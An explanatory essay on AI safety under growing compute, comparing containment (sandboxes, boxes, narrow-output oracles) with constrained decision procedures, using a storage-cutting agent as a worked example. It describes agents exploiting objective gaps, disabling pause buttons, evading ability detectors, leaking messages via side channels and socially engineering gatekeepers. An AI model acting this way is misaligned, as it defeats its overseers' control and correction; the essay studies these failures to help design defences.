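# Keeping an AI agent safe as its computing power grows: containment compared with limits on how it decides

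## Why more computing power can make a safe agent unsafe

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions that bring about some result. Agents range from very simple ones, such as a thermostat, to far more capable ones, such as a program that reads a company's files, writes code and runs it. A plan is an action or sequence of actions that the agent could carry out. The agent's decision procedure is the algorithm that turns its observations into a choice of plan.

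An agent with little computing power may behave well only because it overlooks the harmful plans open to it or fails when it tries them. More computing power can remove that protection. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. Containment, also known as boxing, limits an agent's effects by restricting its physical, network and output channels, whatever the agent is trying to do. The other kind constrains how the agent decides, so that it does not choose certain plans however much computing power it has.

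Most theory in this area describes an agent's aims with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The agent seldom knows for certain which outcome a plan will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability under the plan and adds up the results. The sum is the plan's expected utility:

$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{plan}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

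A maximising agent carries out the plan for which this sum is largest. This operation, called arg max, takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats most optimisation as a variant of arg max.

Nate Soares divides the work of such an agent into three steps in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety (MIRI, 2015). The agent models the world from what it observes, predicts what would happen under various plans, and ranks the predicted outcomes. Soares admits that real systems do not separate these steps so cleanly, but the sketch is good enough to show where extra computing power goes.

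### A planner that searches harder

Suppose a firm uses an agent to cut its data-storage bill. The agent's planner draws candidate plans at random, scores each one, and carries out the best. The score is the expected saving in euros, minus a penalty for any service outage. One candidate moves old files to cheaper disks. It saves €10,000 with probability 0.9 and knocks out a service with probability 0.1, for a net loss of €30,000, so it scores 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 30,000 = €6,000. Nearly all the candidates are ordinary plans like this one, and none of these scores above €12,000.

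The designers left something out, however. They charged for outages, and a backup is not a running service. A plan that deletes every backup saves €25,000, takes nothing down, and outscores every ordinary plan. One candidate in 10,000 is a plan of this kind. If the planner draws n candidates, the chance that at least one of them deletes the backups is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

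With the same code and objective, the chance rises from about 1% with 100 candidates to above 99.99% with 100,000. Because the planner always picks the highest-scoring candidate, this is also the chance that the firm loses its backups.

The last column of the table shows the chosen plan's real value to the firm. It further assumes that ordinary plans are worth exactly what they score, with scores spread evenly between zero and €12,000, and that losing the backups costs €1 million on average after subtracting the saving.

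| Plans searched | Chance of choosing to delete the backups | Average true worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | €5,900 |
| 10 | 0.1% | €9,900 |
| 100 | 1.0% | €1,800 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −€84,300 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | −€627,700 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | about −€1,000,000 |

Searching through more plans improves results at first. Beyond about ten plans, the best ordinary plan can improve only a little, while the chance of disaster keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of plans drawn. This danger can't be detected from the score, because the average winning score rises with every row of the table. The exact turning point depends on the invented numbers, and experiments are needed to find how quickly real systems reach theirs.

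A trial period wouldn't help much either. If the planner searches 100 plans once a month, it has an 89% chance of going a whole year without touching the backups. The firm should therefore expect a clean year, but that would be almost no evidence about how the same planner would behave when searching a thousand times as many plans.

Real searches have exploited omissions of this sort. MIRI cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell designed an oscillating circuit using a genetic algorithm, a search that varies designs and keeps those that score well. One solution did without the capacitors a human engineer would use, and instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares points out that if the experimenters had tested their algorithm on a simulated board that left out radio reception, they would never have noticed this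 possibility. The experiment does not measure how such surprises multiply with computing power, but it shows that even a fairly simple search can find a route nobody thought to rule out.

### Two ways to treat the same planner

Under containment, the firm takes away the planner's password for the backup system. The planner searches and ranks plans as before, but it can no longer delete the backups directly. If it predicts that the deletion will fail, that plan drops in the ranking and another ranks first. Among 100,000 candidates, there may be one that emails an administrator a plausible request to clear the backups, or one that shortens a retention setting the planner can still edit. The barrier has to block every such route, and a longer search considers more of them.

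In an extreme case described by MIRI, a box poses questions and scores the answers, and a learner searches exhaustively for whatever makes the score highest. The learner ends up giving very good answers if the box is indestructible. But if the learner can break it, the best-scoring plan will very likely be to open the box and make it output the top score forever.

A constrained decision procedure would leave the password as it is and limit which plans the planner may choose. In one version, a capable but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes plans with evidence for them. A simpler, trusted component, the verifier, accepts a plan only if the evidence shows that every file the firm holds today will still be recoverable afterwards. If no plan passes, the agent follows a fallback policy and leaves the storage unchanged. Plans that the procedure allows the agent to carry out are called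 admissible. If the verifier makes no mistakes, deleting the backups is inadmissible whether the planner searches 100 plans or 100 billion.

The specification, the formal statement of what counts as acceptable, may itself omit something important. For example, if it requires only that the firm's files remain recoverable, it would allow a plan that moves them all to a free public server, where outsiders could read them. A search with more computing power may therefore still find flaws in the barrier under containment, or in the verifier and its specification under a constrained procedure. A firm can use containment and a constrained procedure together.

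### What grows when computing power grows

"More computing power" covers several different changes, and they do not strengthen the same part of the agent.

More training improves the world model, the description of the environment that the agent uses to predict what its plans will do. If the agent also learns which plans to propose, training improves those candidate plans too. Suppose the storage planner learns that plans involving backups tend to score well, and the share of its candidates that delete backups rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A search of only 100 plans then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that deletes backups. Limiting the length of the search does not protect against this.

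Longer search at run time lets the agent compare more plans, or follow each one further into the future, without changing the world model or the ranking. The worked example uses this kind of growth. Running more copies can have the same effect, since a thousand copies that search 100 plans each will examine 100,000. If the firm carries out only the best plan overall, the risk is 99.995%, as in the table. If every copy acts on its own best plan, about ten of the thousand will choose to delete backups. Copies also let the agent act in many places at once, which matters to anyone building a barrier.

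Faster hardware alone doesn't improve any of the three steps. It lets an agent search more before the same deadline or make more decisions in a day, and it leaves people less time to step in. If the agent still considers 100 plans per decision, the risk per decision stays at 1%, but at 100 decisions a day the daily risk is 63%.

An agent that can modify itself can change any of its parts, including its ranking, the limit on its search and any check its designers added. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent inside the world it acts on is made of the same stuff as the rest of that world, so it can change its own workings. This makes it hard to be sure that the agent will make only helpful changes and keep its original goals.

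Several of these kinds of growth also let the agent consider plans that it could not consider before. Manfred, a commenter on Soares's LessWrong essay *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), gave the example of an agent that wants stamps. A childlike version can only buy them. A version as clever as a person might take a job to pay for stamps, steal the money, or buy a printing press, and a much cleverer one might take over the world to make more. While the agent has few options, many different sets of preferences would produce the same good behaviour, so watching the weak version cannot show which set the agent has.

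Jacob Cannell proposed testing safety early, on small populations of childlike AIs. He divided superintelligence into size, speed and quality, and held that designers could control all three. Manfred replied that the important question is whether the test results carry over to an agent with more of these, not whether designers can control them during the test. He seems to be right about that.

### When the objective is correct

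A better objective would have saved the firm's backups, but even a perfect objective does not guarantee that extra computing power is harmless. Demski and Garrabrant work through a small example, the five-and-ten problem. An agent must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its utility is the money it gets. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

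If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of a statement P would make P true, then the system can prove P. Let P be "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent will find it and take the five, because 5 is more than 0. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an if-statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent knows its own source code and can prove all of this about itself, and Löb's theorem then guarantees a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five, which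 leaves it with five dollars less than if it had taken the ten.

This example is a few lines of pseudocode that nobody would deploy, and Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. Still, the problem is how the agent reasons about actions it will not take, not a misstated objective. The fault does not show up when the search is short, and further thought does not correct it.

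### Why theorists assume unlimited computing power

Arguments like this one suppose more computing power than any machine has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, defends them in his essay *Unbounded analysis*, using chess as the main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could run it, and it took another 47 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. But Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe had not. Yudkowsky argues that when nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, people are still confused about the nature of the work, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to address that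 confusion in a simplified setting.

MIRI applies the test to an agent that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter and has a very simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program. The standard brute-force method tries every possible program as a hypothesis about the world, but it uses only the predictions each one produces. The agent cannot look inside a hypothesis to count the carbon atoms, and more computing power does not give it a way to do so.

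For agents that maximise a reward signal, the counterpart of Shannon's program is AIXI, due to Marcus Hutter. Demski and Garrabrant write its choice of action at step k as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step that counts. The sum on the right runs over every program q that reproduces these observations and rewards when the universal computer U runs it on these actions. A program of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so shorter programs count for more. The rest of the formula covers all sequences of future actions and gives the next action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but Yudkowsky (2015) describes a variant, AIXItl, which uses only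 programs shorter than a length l that run within a time t, and which needs a vast but finite computer.

AIXI, the best-understood powerful agent in the theory, is fully specified, so its failures can be stated exactly, such as its tendency to seize control of its own reward signal. But the theory assumes that AIXI is perfectly contained, with a barrier that lets only observations, rewards and actions pass between it and its environment. If the barrier leaks, so that the agent can damage or alter itself, nobody has a full solution even with unlimited computing power, according to *Unbounded analysis*.

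Yudkowsky lists several drawbacks of the method. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes go uncaught, and results may not carry over to realistic systems. A theorist can also write a symbol for "the ideal goodness of a chess move" and forget that no procedure computes it, and it is easy to make the same mistake with "safe."

Cannell suggested that unlimited computing power may make the designer's problem harder. He argued that an agent with unlimited power will extrapolate its world model far into the future, where the possibilities branch exponentially, and that it is almost impossible to define sensible values over such a model. He would start with a small model and extend the model and the values together, as children do. Soares, replying as So8res, disagreed on the grounds that a designer can always leave the extra power unused, so at worst the problem gets no easier. Cannell then explained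 that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. Kaj Sotala made a milder claim, that assuming unlimited power draws attention to the wrong questions.

Soares has the stronger argument about the designer, but his reply doesn't cover an agent that is already running, which uses whatever computing power it has. Leaving power unused amounts to capping the agent's search. The storage planner is safe under its cap of 100 plans only until somebody raises the cap, retrains the planner or starts more copies.

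Another commenter in the thread, eli_sennesh, stated the requirement that Cannell's early tests would have to meet: guarantees obtained with few resources must remain strong when the system gets more. The omnipotence test applies this requirement to the extreme case by asking whether an agent would stay harmless if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. For both containment and constrained decision procedures, the question is therefore which safety properties hold at every level of computing power, and what assumptions each depends on. Unlike the cap of 100 plans, "No backup-deleting plan is admissible" can be such a property if the verifier is free of errors, its model of the storage system is accurate, and the agent can act only through the verifier.

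## Testing whether safety depends on the agent being weak

The storage planner fails the omnipotence test because, with unlimited knowledge and power, it would delete the backups, or do something that saved more money and harmed the firm more.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a short article last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky says an advanced AI should stay aligned with its designers' intentions, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely, even if it suddenly gained this knowledge and power. An agent that stops and waits for its users therefore passes the test. He says designers of any agent meant to act in the real world should treat a predicted failure as a bug, however unlikely the circumstances.

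One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that nobody can be sure of the limits of what an advanced agent can do, or how fast it will do it. His *AI safety mindset* illustrates this with an example from computer security. A builder proves that a program will perform a dangerous action only when it receives the right password, and that it never replies anything except "Yep" or "Nope". He puts the machine in a fortress with a single cable to the outside. But the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right letter. An attacker who times a million guesses can work out the password letter by letter. The builder's proof was correct, but his design relied on an unexamined assumption about what outsiders could learn. He would not have needed to think of the timing trick if he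 had applied the omnipotence test, because he would have supposed that the attacker already knew the password and asked what the machine would do then.

The other reason is that a failure under absurd conditions often has an ordinary cause. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode, its engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment were due for a century, because the program must be mishandling some more general case. The example of the storage planner deleting the backups revealed a general fault in its objective, which puts no value on a backup.

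### Why an unsuccessful search for harm is still a fault

The omnipotence test is a special case of a broader design rule. According to *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, an AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. When the article refers to what an AI "wants", this can simply mean, for a planner, that it ranks plans leading to some outcome above plans that don't.

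Suppose designers try to keep an agent off the Internet by cutting the cable. If the agent ranks plans that use the Internet highly, it will keep searching for a way to connect, and the designers are relying on that search to fail. The search wastes computing power even if it fails, and it may cover a kind of plan the designers never imagined, such as sending mobile-phone signals by varying how the machine reads its memory. Even if the designers had closed every route, they would struggle to confirm it.

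Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, concludes that designers should start with an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and treat boxes and the lack of a network connection as backstops. Nuclear power stations have concrete shells in case the core melts down, but no station's operating plan includes a meltdown. Similarly, an agent's designers first assume every barrier will fail and try to make the agent harmless anyway. Then they assume this attempt failed, and add barriers that could hold an agent of realistic power.

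Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* divides the first line of defence into directing and limiting. Directing means getting the agent to pursue the right ends in some domain. Limiting means keeping it from thinking or acting in domains where its designers haven't achieved that. If the agent suddenly gets an Internet connection, a directed agent uses it well, while a limited one leaves it alone. The second line of defence is opposing, which means containment. Constrained decision procedures are mostly a form of limiting.

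### Applying the test to three agents

Yudkowsky does not set out the test as a procedure, but his article implies one:

1. List every point at which the design relies on the agent not knowing something or not being able to do something.
2. Take one of these assumptions and suppose that it is false.
3. Work out what the code, as written, would do.
4. If the result is harmful, change the code so that the agent pauses or fails safely, and move on to the next assumption.

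Suppose the storage planner is on the company network, and a technician watches for unexpected gains in its abilities, ready to press a pause button. This safeguard works only if the gains come slowly enough for her to react. If she needs five minutes and the planner now makes a decision every second, it will have made 300 decisions by the time she presses the button. At the earlier risk of 1% per decision, there is a 95% chance that the backups will be gone by then.

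The design also assumes that the planner can't interfere with the button. If it can, a planner that understands the button will try to disable it, because it saves no money while paused. According to the Arbital article, the obvious repairs mostly replace this problem with another. If the programmers reward the planner for having a button, it will keep the button and stop people from pressing it. If they make it favour a pause whenever the staff want one, it gains by persuading the staff not to want one. If they make it favour shutting down once somebody presses the button, it may first build another program to finish the job. The article describes finding a general solution as a major open problem.

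In Yudkowsky's alternative, the agent's planner checks its abilities against those its programmers have approved, and suspends itself when it finds a new one. Safety then no longer depends on how quickly anyone reacts. An agent that became omnipotent overnight might have no safe way to use its power, but it would only have to notice that something strange had happened and stop.

This design still assumes that the detector recognises a new ability. If the planner finds an administrator's password in an old email, the detector might record only that it has read another file. If the planner's ranking favours plans that use the password, then by searching for savings it is partly searching for abilities that the detector misses. The agent therefore passes only if its ranking does not favour getting round the detector, which is much the same problem as the one with the button.

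A third planner is allowed to carry out only plans from an approved list, such as "move files unused for a year to a cheaper disk". If it suddenly controlled the whole Internet, nothing would happen, because no approved plan uses the Internet. Unlimited knowledge is a harder test, because the approved plan lets the planner choose the disk, and a planner that knew everything about the hardware might choose one that is about to fail because it is the cheapest. So an approved plan has to be safe however the planner fills in the details.

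### The nearest unblocked strategy

Forbidding each plan that reveals a failure tends to work poorly, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains. When designers penalise the plan that an agent ranks highest, the agent's next choice may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

Suppose the firm adds a €1 million penalty for deleting a backup. The planner might then set every backup to expire within the hour, which saves €24,000 and does not count as a deletion. No ordinary plan scores above €12,000, so the planner will prefer any harmful substitute that does. The penalty has to cover every such substitute, but the programmers have so far seen only one such plan.

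In the article's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until, with more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise this, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it sets out to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug so that people take it voluntarily. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

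If U is the agent's utility function in round i, P the penalty that the programmers add, and A the set of plans it can think of, each round has the form

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i, \qquad X_{i+1} = \arg\max_{X \in A_{i+1}} U_{i+1}(X)$$

The programmers choose the penalty after looking at the old set of plans, but the agent maximises over the new and larger one.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent must select plans by a criterion that similar plans also satisfy, such as their consequences. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant plans that resemble a bad one. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer can check every square and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. This isn't true of chess, where the rules define exactly which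 final positions are wins, so a program's designers don't have to keep patching its criteria for a good position.

Some evidence of this pattern comes from outside thought experiments. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt one that barely complies. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the rules changed and Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed. Neither case shows how often the pattern would occur in a modern agent.

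Another commenter, whom the Arbital article's author calls Paul, agreed with the argument but doubted that it mattered, because sensible people would not build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of improvised penalties. The author expected that the agents Paul preferred, which choose actions people would approve of, would also end up maximising over a rich set of options once somebody worked out the details.

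### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

A forbidden list permits everything that nobody thought to include. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 would destroy the backups, and the firm's list catches 99 of every 100 such plans. One candidate in a million is then a destructive plan that the list misses. A search of 10,000 candidates has a 1% risk of disaster, compared with 63% without the list, but a search of a million candidates brings the risk back to 63%. The list only allows the firm to search a hundred times as many candidates at the same risk. Even this is optimistic, because the programmers wrote the list with today's options in mind, and it will probably catch a smaller share of the destructive plans that the agent finds with a better world model.

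A planner limited to a list of 200 approved plans still has to choose one of them, even if it considers a billion candidates. It can't use a new plan until somebody approves it, so the firm also loses the good plans among the billion that aren't on the list.

Few firms could write out every acceptable plan, so the agent has to generalise from approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates how this can go wrong with a set of numbers. Suppose somebody accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19, and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A rule that admits just the four examples is safer, but it would never allow anything new. The article proposes that an agent learn a rule that is simple and admits as little as possible.

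With an allowed list, designers would not have to foresee every danger. An AI that has seen five good burritos and learned a narrow rule for making a sixth should leave out botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine, even if nobody showed it a poisoned burrito. If it needs an unusual step, it can flag the step for a person to check. According to the article, a powerful search may still find a dangerous case inside a narrow rule. An allowed list keeps the set of permitted plans from growing as the number of options grows, but it doesn't make the plans already permitted safe.

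*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes improving the forbidden list by having the agent learn the purpose behind it. A cleaning robot whose owner forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, should conclude that it must not break any vases. The author hoped that enough rules about vases, cats and paintings might even lead an AI to infer that it must not imprison small children. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple general rules anyway. Another replied that this helps only when the rule the designers want is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is often the button itself, and an agent that learns this will try to get the button pressed. The author later wrote in the comments that they no longer really agreed with the essay.

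### Robustness to scale and scalable control

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant considers smaller changes in capability as well as the extreme one. He wants a design to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when its capabilities change in any of three ways.

Robustness to scaling up means that safety does not depend on the agent being weak. Garrabrant checks for this by imagining that the agent actually maximised whatever it is optimising for, which is close to the omnipotence test. Robustness to scaling down means that safety does not depend on the agent being strong enough. He describes an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on the predictions. If it predicts badly, its errors may multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal. Robustness to relative scale means that safety does not depend on the agent's parts being about equally capable. If one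 part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Omnipotence test for AI safety* imagines the whole agent becoming more powerful. In the comments, an objector asked whether a design should also survive one subsystem becoming omniscient but not the others. The objector thought this ambitious and probably unnecessary, because large gaps between subsystems would probably be noticed and designers could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be. The reply was that the agent should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or suspend itself.

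That reply requires a way to measure the gap. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) offers one for language models. It fits a power law to the ratio of a model's errors in two settings as training compute grows, using 255 models trained for the purpose. The fitted curve indicates whether the gap widens, narrows or persists. The paper did not compare a suggester with a checker, so its method is more useful here than its results.

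Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Scalable AI control* calls for control techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems improve. Christiano thinks scaling only makes sense with respect to a particular kind of progress, and he starts with foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimisation. He considers "scalable AI control" a more widely acceptable term than "omni-safety".

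He also rejects safe techniques whose performance doesn't keep up as learning improves. A car that learns by copying human drivers will copy their delay in reacting to brake lights, however good its learning becomes. In a set of slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) adds that an aligned system should be nearly as efficient as the system it is modelled on, because otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

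The two standards can therefore give different results. An agent that suspends itself whenever it gains a new ability could pass the omnipotence test but fail Christiano's, because it would become less and less useful compared with its rivals. A technique that copes with any foreseeable improvement in hardware could meet Christiano's standard and still fail the omnipotence test, if the agent would become harmful after learning some fact that its designers assumed it would never learn.

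### Is the test too strict, or not strict enough?

No real agent will be omnipotent, but Yudkowsky says the test is meant to keep safety from depending on guesses about an agent's limits, not to forecast its abilities. He still considers it reasonable to estimate those limits when designing the second line of defence. His argument seems right for abilities that nobody can measure well, such as persuasion, but less convincing where designers can enumerate every option, as in noughts and crosses, because the limit there isn't a guess.

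A related objection comes from engineering. Universal Principles of Design's *Scaling Fallacy* warns against assuming that what works at one scale will work at another. A leafcutter ant carries about 50 times its own weight, but a 200-pound ant could lift only about 50 pounds. Engineers deal with this by rating a bridge for a certain weight and keeping heavier lorries off it. One could likewise rate an agent for a certain amount of computing power and keep it within that limit.

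Yudkowsky points out that a bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer has to find a design against which every possible attack fails. Surviving every attack so far is only evidence that the next one will fail too. Traffic does not search a bridge for its weakest girder, but an agent that searches through whatever its designers left open puts them closer to the security engineer's position. He concedes that the security engineer's standard would be excessive for a word processor, whose makers can often wait for a customer to complain.

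Garrabrant concedes that robustness to scale is so difficult that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and be careful not to push them too far. The firm's cap of 100 plans is one such precaution. It can be reasonable if somebody enforces it and recalculates it after each round of training.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* also proposes starting within a safe range. Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions on inputs where failure does little harm, and then study whether the behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. This works only if the AI is not faking good behaviour in the first stage, and according to the essay, the methods for preventing this could easily fail.

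The omnipotence test can also be too lenient, because a design that passes may fail when one of its parts is weak. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) applies this criticism to any scheme that works only if carried out almost perfectly. For example, if researchers could read everything an AI was thinking, they could catch every problem in advance, but merely good tools might miss a crucial thought. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay was less worried, since engineers can test whether a component performs well above the level at which the system would fail.

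A commenter on *Robustness to Scaling Down* suggested using both tests. Designers would first imagine the whole agent with absurd amounts of power. They would then imagine that one part had stopped working, even if that should never happen, and ask whether the other parts would exploit the failure. For the self-pausing storage planner, they would imagine that the detector had stopped working. The planner would then use the administrator's password and delete the backups, because its ranking gives them no value.

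## Containing the agent

Suppose the storage planner's detector has failed and the planner would delete the backups if it could. The firm can still try to prevent the deletion. To do so, the firm has to decide which physical and network channels to close, then how much the planner may output, and then who may act on that output.

### Closing the channels

The firm could run the planner on a machine with no network connection and give it a list of files on a disk. The planner then can't log in to the backup system or email an administrator. But it can't see the results of its plans either, so somebody has to bring it a new list every month and carry out its plans by hand.

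Disconnecting an AI from the network may not stop it from sending messages out. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong, defines a box as a collection of failsafes that confine a system. An AI with free access to the Internet is in a "trivial box", which has no failsafes. According to the essay, a poor box might leak messages even through changes in the speed of a cooling fan, so a serious one needs physical shielding as well as good network security.

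Companies mostly run agents in something weaker called a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that still gives the agent files, tools and often a network. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 for grading sandboxes. The scheme splits a sandbox into seven layers, such as the boundaries around the agent's files and its network, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A restriction that the agent can simply ignore scores 1. One that the agent can't get round from inside, but that an operator could change, scores 2. One that the core of the operating system enforces irreversibly scores 3. The scores are based on how a barrier works and don't measure how capable an agent must be to get through it.

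### Narrowing the output

Closing every channel would make the planner safe, but the firm would get no plan. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracle AIs, which act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, since people act on the answers they read.

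An oracle's influence through an answer depends partly on how many different answers it could have given. An n-bit answer is one of 2^n possible messages. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of these messages would lead its reader into a disaster, assuming that one message in 10,000 would do so.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages | Chance that at least one is disastrous |
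|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| A choice from a numbered list | 10 | 1,024 | 9.7% |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 | above 99.99% |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | about 10^7,225 | above 99.99% |

The figure for the page counts every string of characters, most of which are gibberish. But even if each character of English text carries only about one bit of information, the number of possible pages still has 904 digits.

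With a single yes/no answer, the firm can decide in advance what it will do in either case. It will move the 2019 invoices to a cheaper disk if the answer is yes and leave them where they are if it is no. As long as both responses are acceptable, the oracle's cleverness and aims don't matter, because the worst it can do is give the less useful answer. Unlike most barriers, this one would survive the omnipotence test, provided that the answer is the only thing that gets out. With ten bits, somebody would have to approve 1,024 responses, which is tedious but possible, whereas nobody could approve a response to every possible page of text.

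Counting bits can be misleading. Answers add up, so a firm that asks one yes/no question a day has received 365 bits after a year. The time of an answer also carries information. If the oracle can reply at any second within an hour, it chooses among 7,200 combinations of answer and time, or nearly 13 bits, unless the firm releases every answer on the hour. The number of bits limits how many responses the oracle can choose between, but it doesn't limit how much harm each one does, so a single bit can be disastrous if the question is "Should we delete the backups?"

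The 2022 essay treats this as a trade between what people learn from a channel and the risk that the AI uses it to manipulate them. If reading the output is worth B, and with probability p it leads to a loss of C, people should open the channel only when

$$B > p \times C$$

Suppose a report from the planner saves the firm €5,000, and a report that tricks an administrator into clearing the backups costs it €1 million. The firm should read the report only if the chance of a trick is below 0.5%. An automated test that returns a whole-number percentage reveals less than seven bits, so the essay recommends such tests over having people read everything the AI writes. The most informative tests per bit would run first, followed by tests that output more bits only if the AI passes.

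This leads to the essay's odd recommendation to stop adding researchers, or tools for looking inside the model, past some point. As an AI gets better at manipulating people, p rises, and each addition eventually does more harm than good. Applying this rule well requires a good estimate of p, which the essay acknowledges would be difficult to make for an AI of unknown ability.

### An oracle that can only report a proof

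Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, which he describes on Arbital, makes the channel almost as narrow as it can be. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all their theorems. People give the machine a theorem, and a powerful, untrusted AI inside the box searches for a proof. A simple program then checks the proof line by line and, if every line follows, reports that the theorem has a proof. Nobody outside sees the proof, because it might contain a message.

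The AI can't make the machine report a proof that doesn't exist, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. It can withhold a proof it has found, so it still has some influence over what people learn. But people who understand the design will read silence as "no proof yet", not as "false". The report is reliable as long as the checking program has no bugs and the axioms are sound.

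This design is hard to use. Yudkowsky is interested in using AI to protect the world from more dangerous AIs, and he points out that nobody has described a set of theorems for which knowing that proofs exist would be enough to do this. The storage firm needs much less. Its engineers could write a script that moves files, state as a theorem that every file in a mathematical model of the storage system is recoverable after the script runs, and ask the oracle whether that theorem has a proof. The answer would give them one useful bit of information, but they would have to write the script and the theorem themselves, and the result would apply to the real disks only if they behaved like the model.

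### Who may act on the answer

When a boxed agent can give longer answers, containment also depends on the people who read them. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* describes social engineering, or manipulating people into breaking their own security rules, as probably the main way a box could fail. Its example is a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA model, came to believe it was "a sweet kid", and made confidential information about it public, even though LaMDA was almost certainly not trying to bring this about.

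In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky tested the idea in role-playing games over text. He played an AI in a box, and volunteers who doubted that any AI could talk its way out played the gatekeeper. Some let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded them, and a handful of games is weak evidence about how trained staff with a strict procedure would do. The 2022 essay proposes scoring the game so that researchers could compare different kinds of box. The gatekeeper would earn points for each scientific question the "AI" answered correctly and lose many points if it escaped.

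The essay also suggests delaying important decisions, requiring several people to agree, and training staff to resist manipulation. The storage firm might have one administrator read the planner's argument and a second see only the list of files to move. The argument can't mislead the second administrator, but she also misses any good reasons it contains. This works for short lists. If the planner hands over a program to run, checking it is much harder, and no method can recognise every harmful program.

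Careful approval is slow too. If each plan takes an hour to check, a planner that produces 100 plans a day needs more than 12 full-time checkers, and faster hardware makes the queue longer. People are then tempted to check less carefully as the planner becomes more capable.

### What speaks for containment

Despite these difficulties, containment has an advantage over constrained decision procedures. The firm can take away the planner's password without knowing what the planner is trying to do, or whether it makes sense to describe it as trying to do anything. The firm doesn't need a formal definition of harm, and it can apply the same barrier to next year's planner even if that one works quite differently inside.

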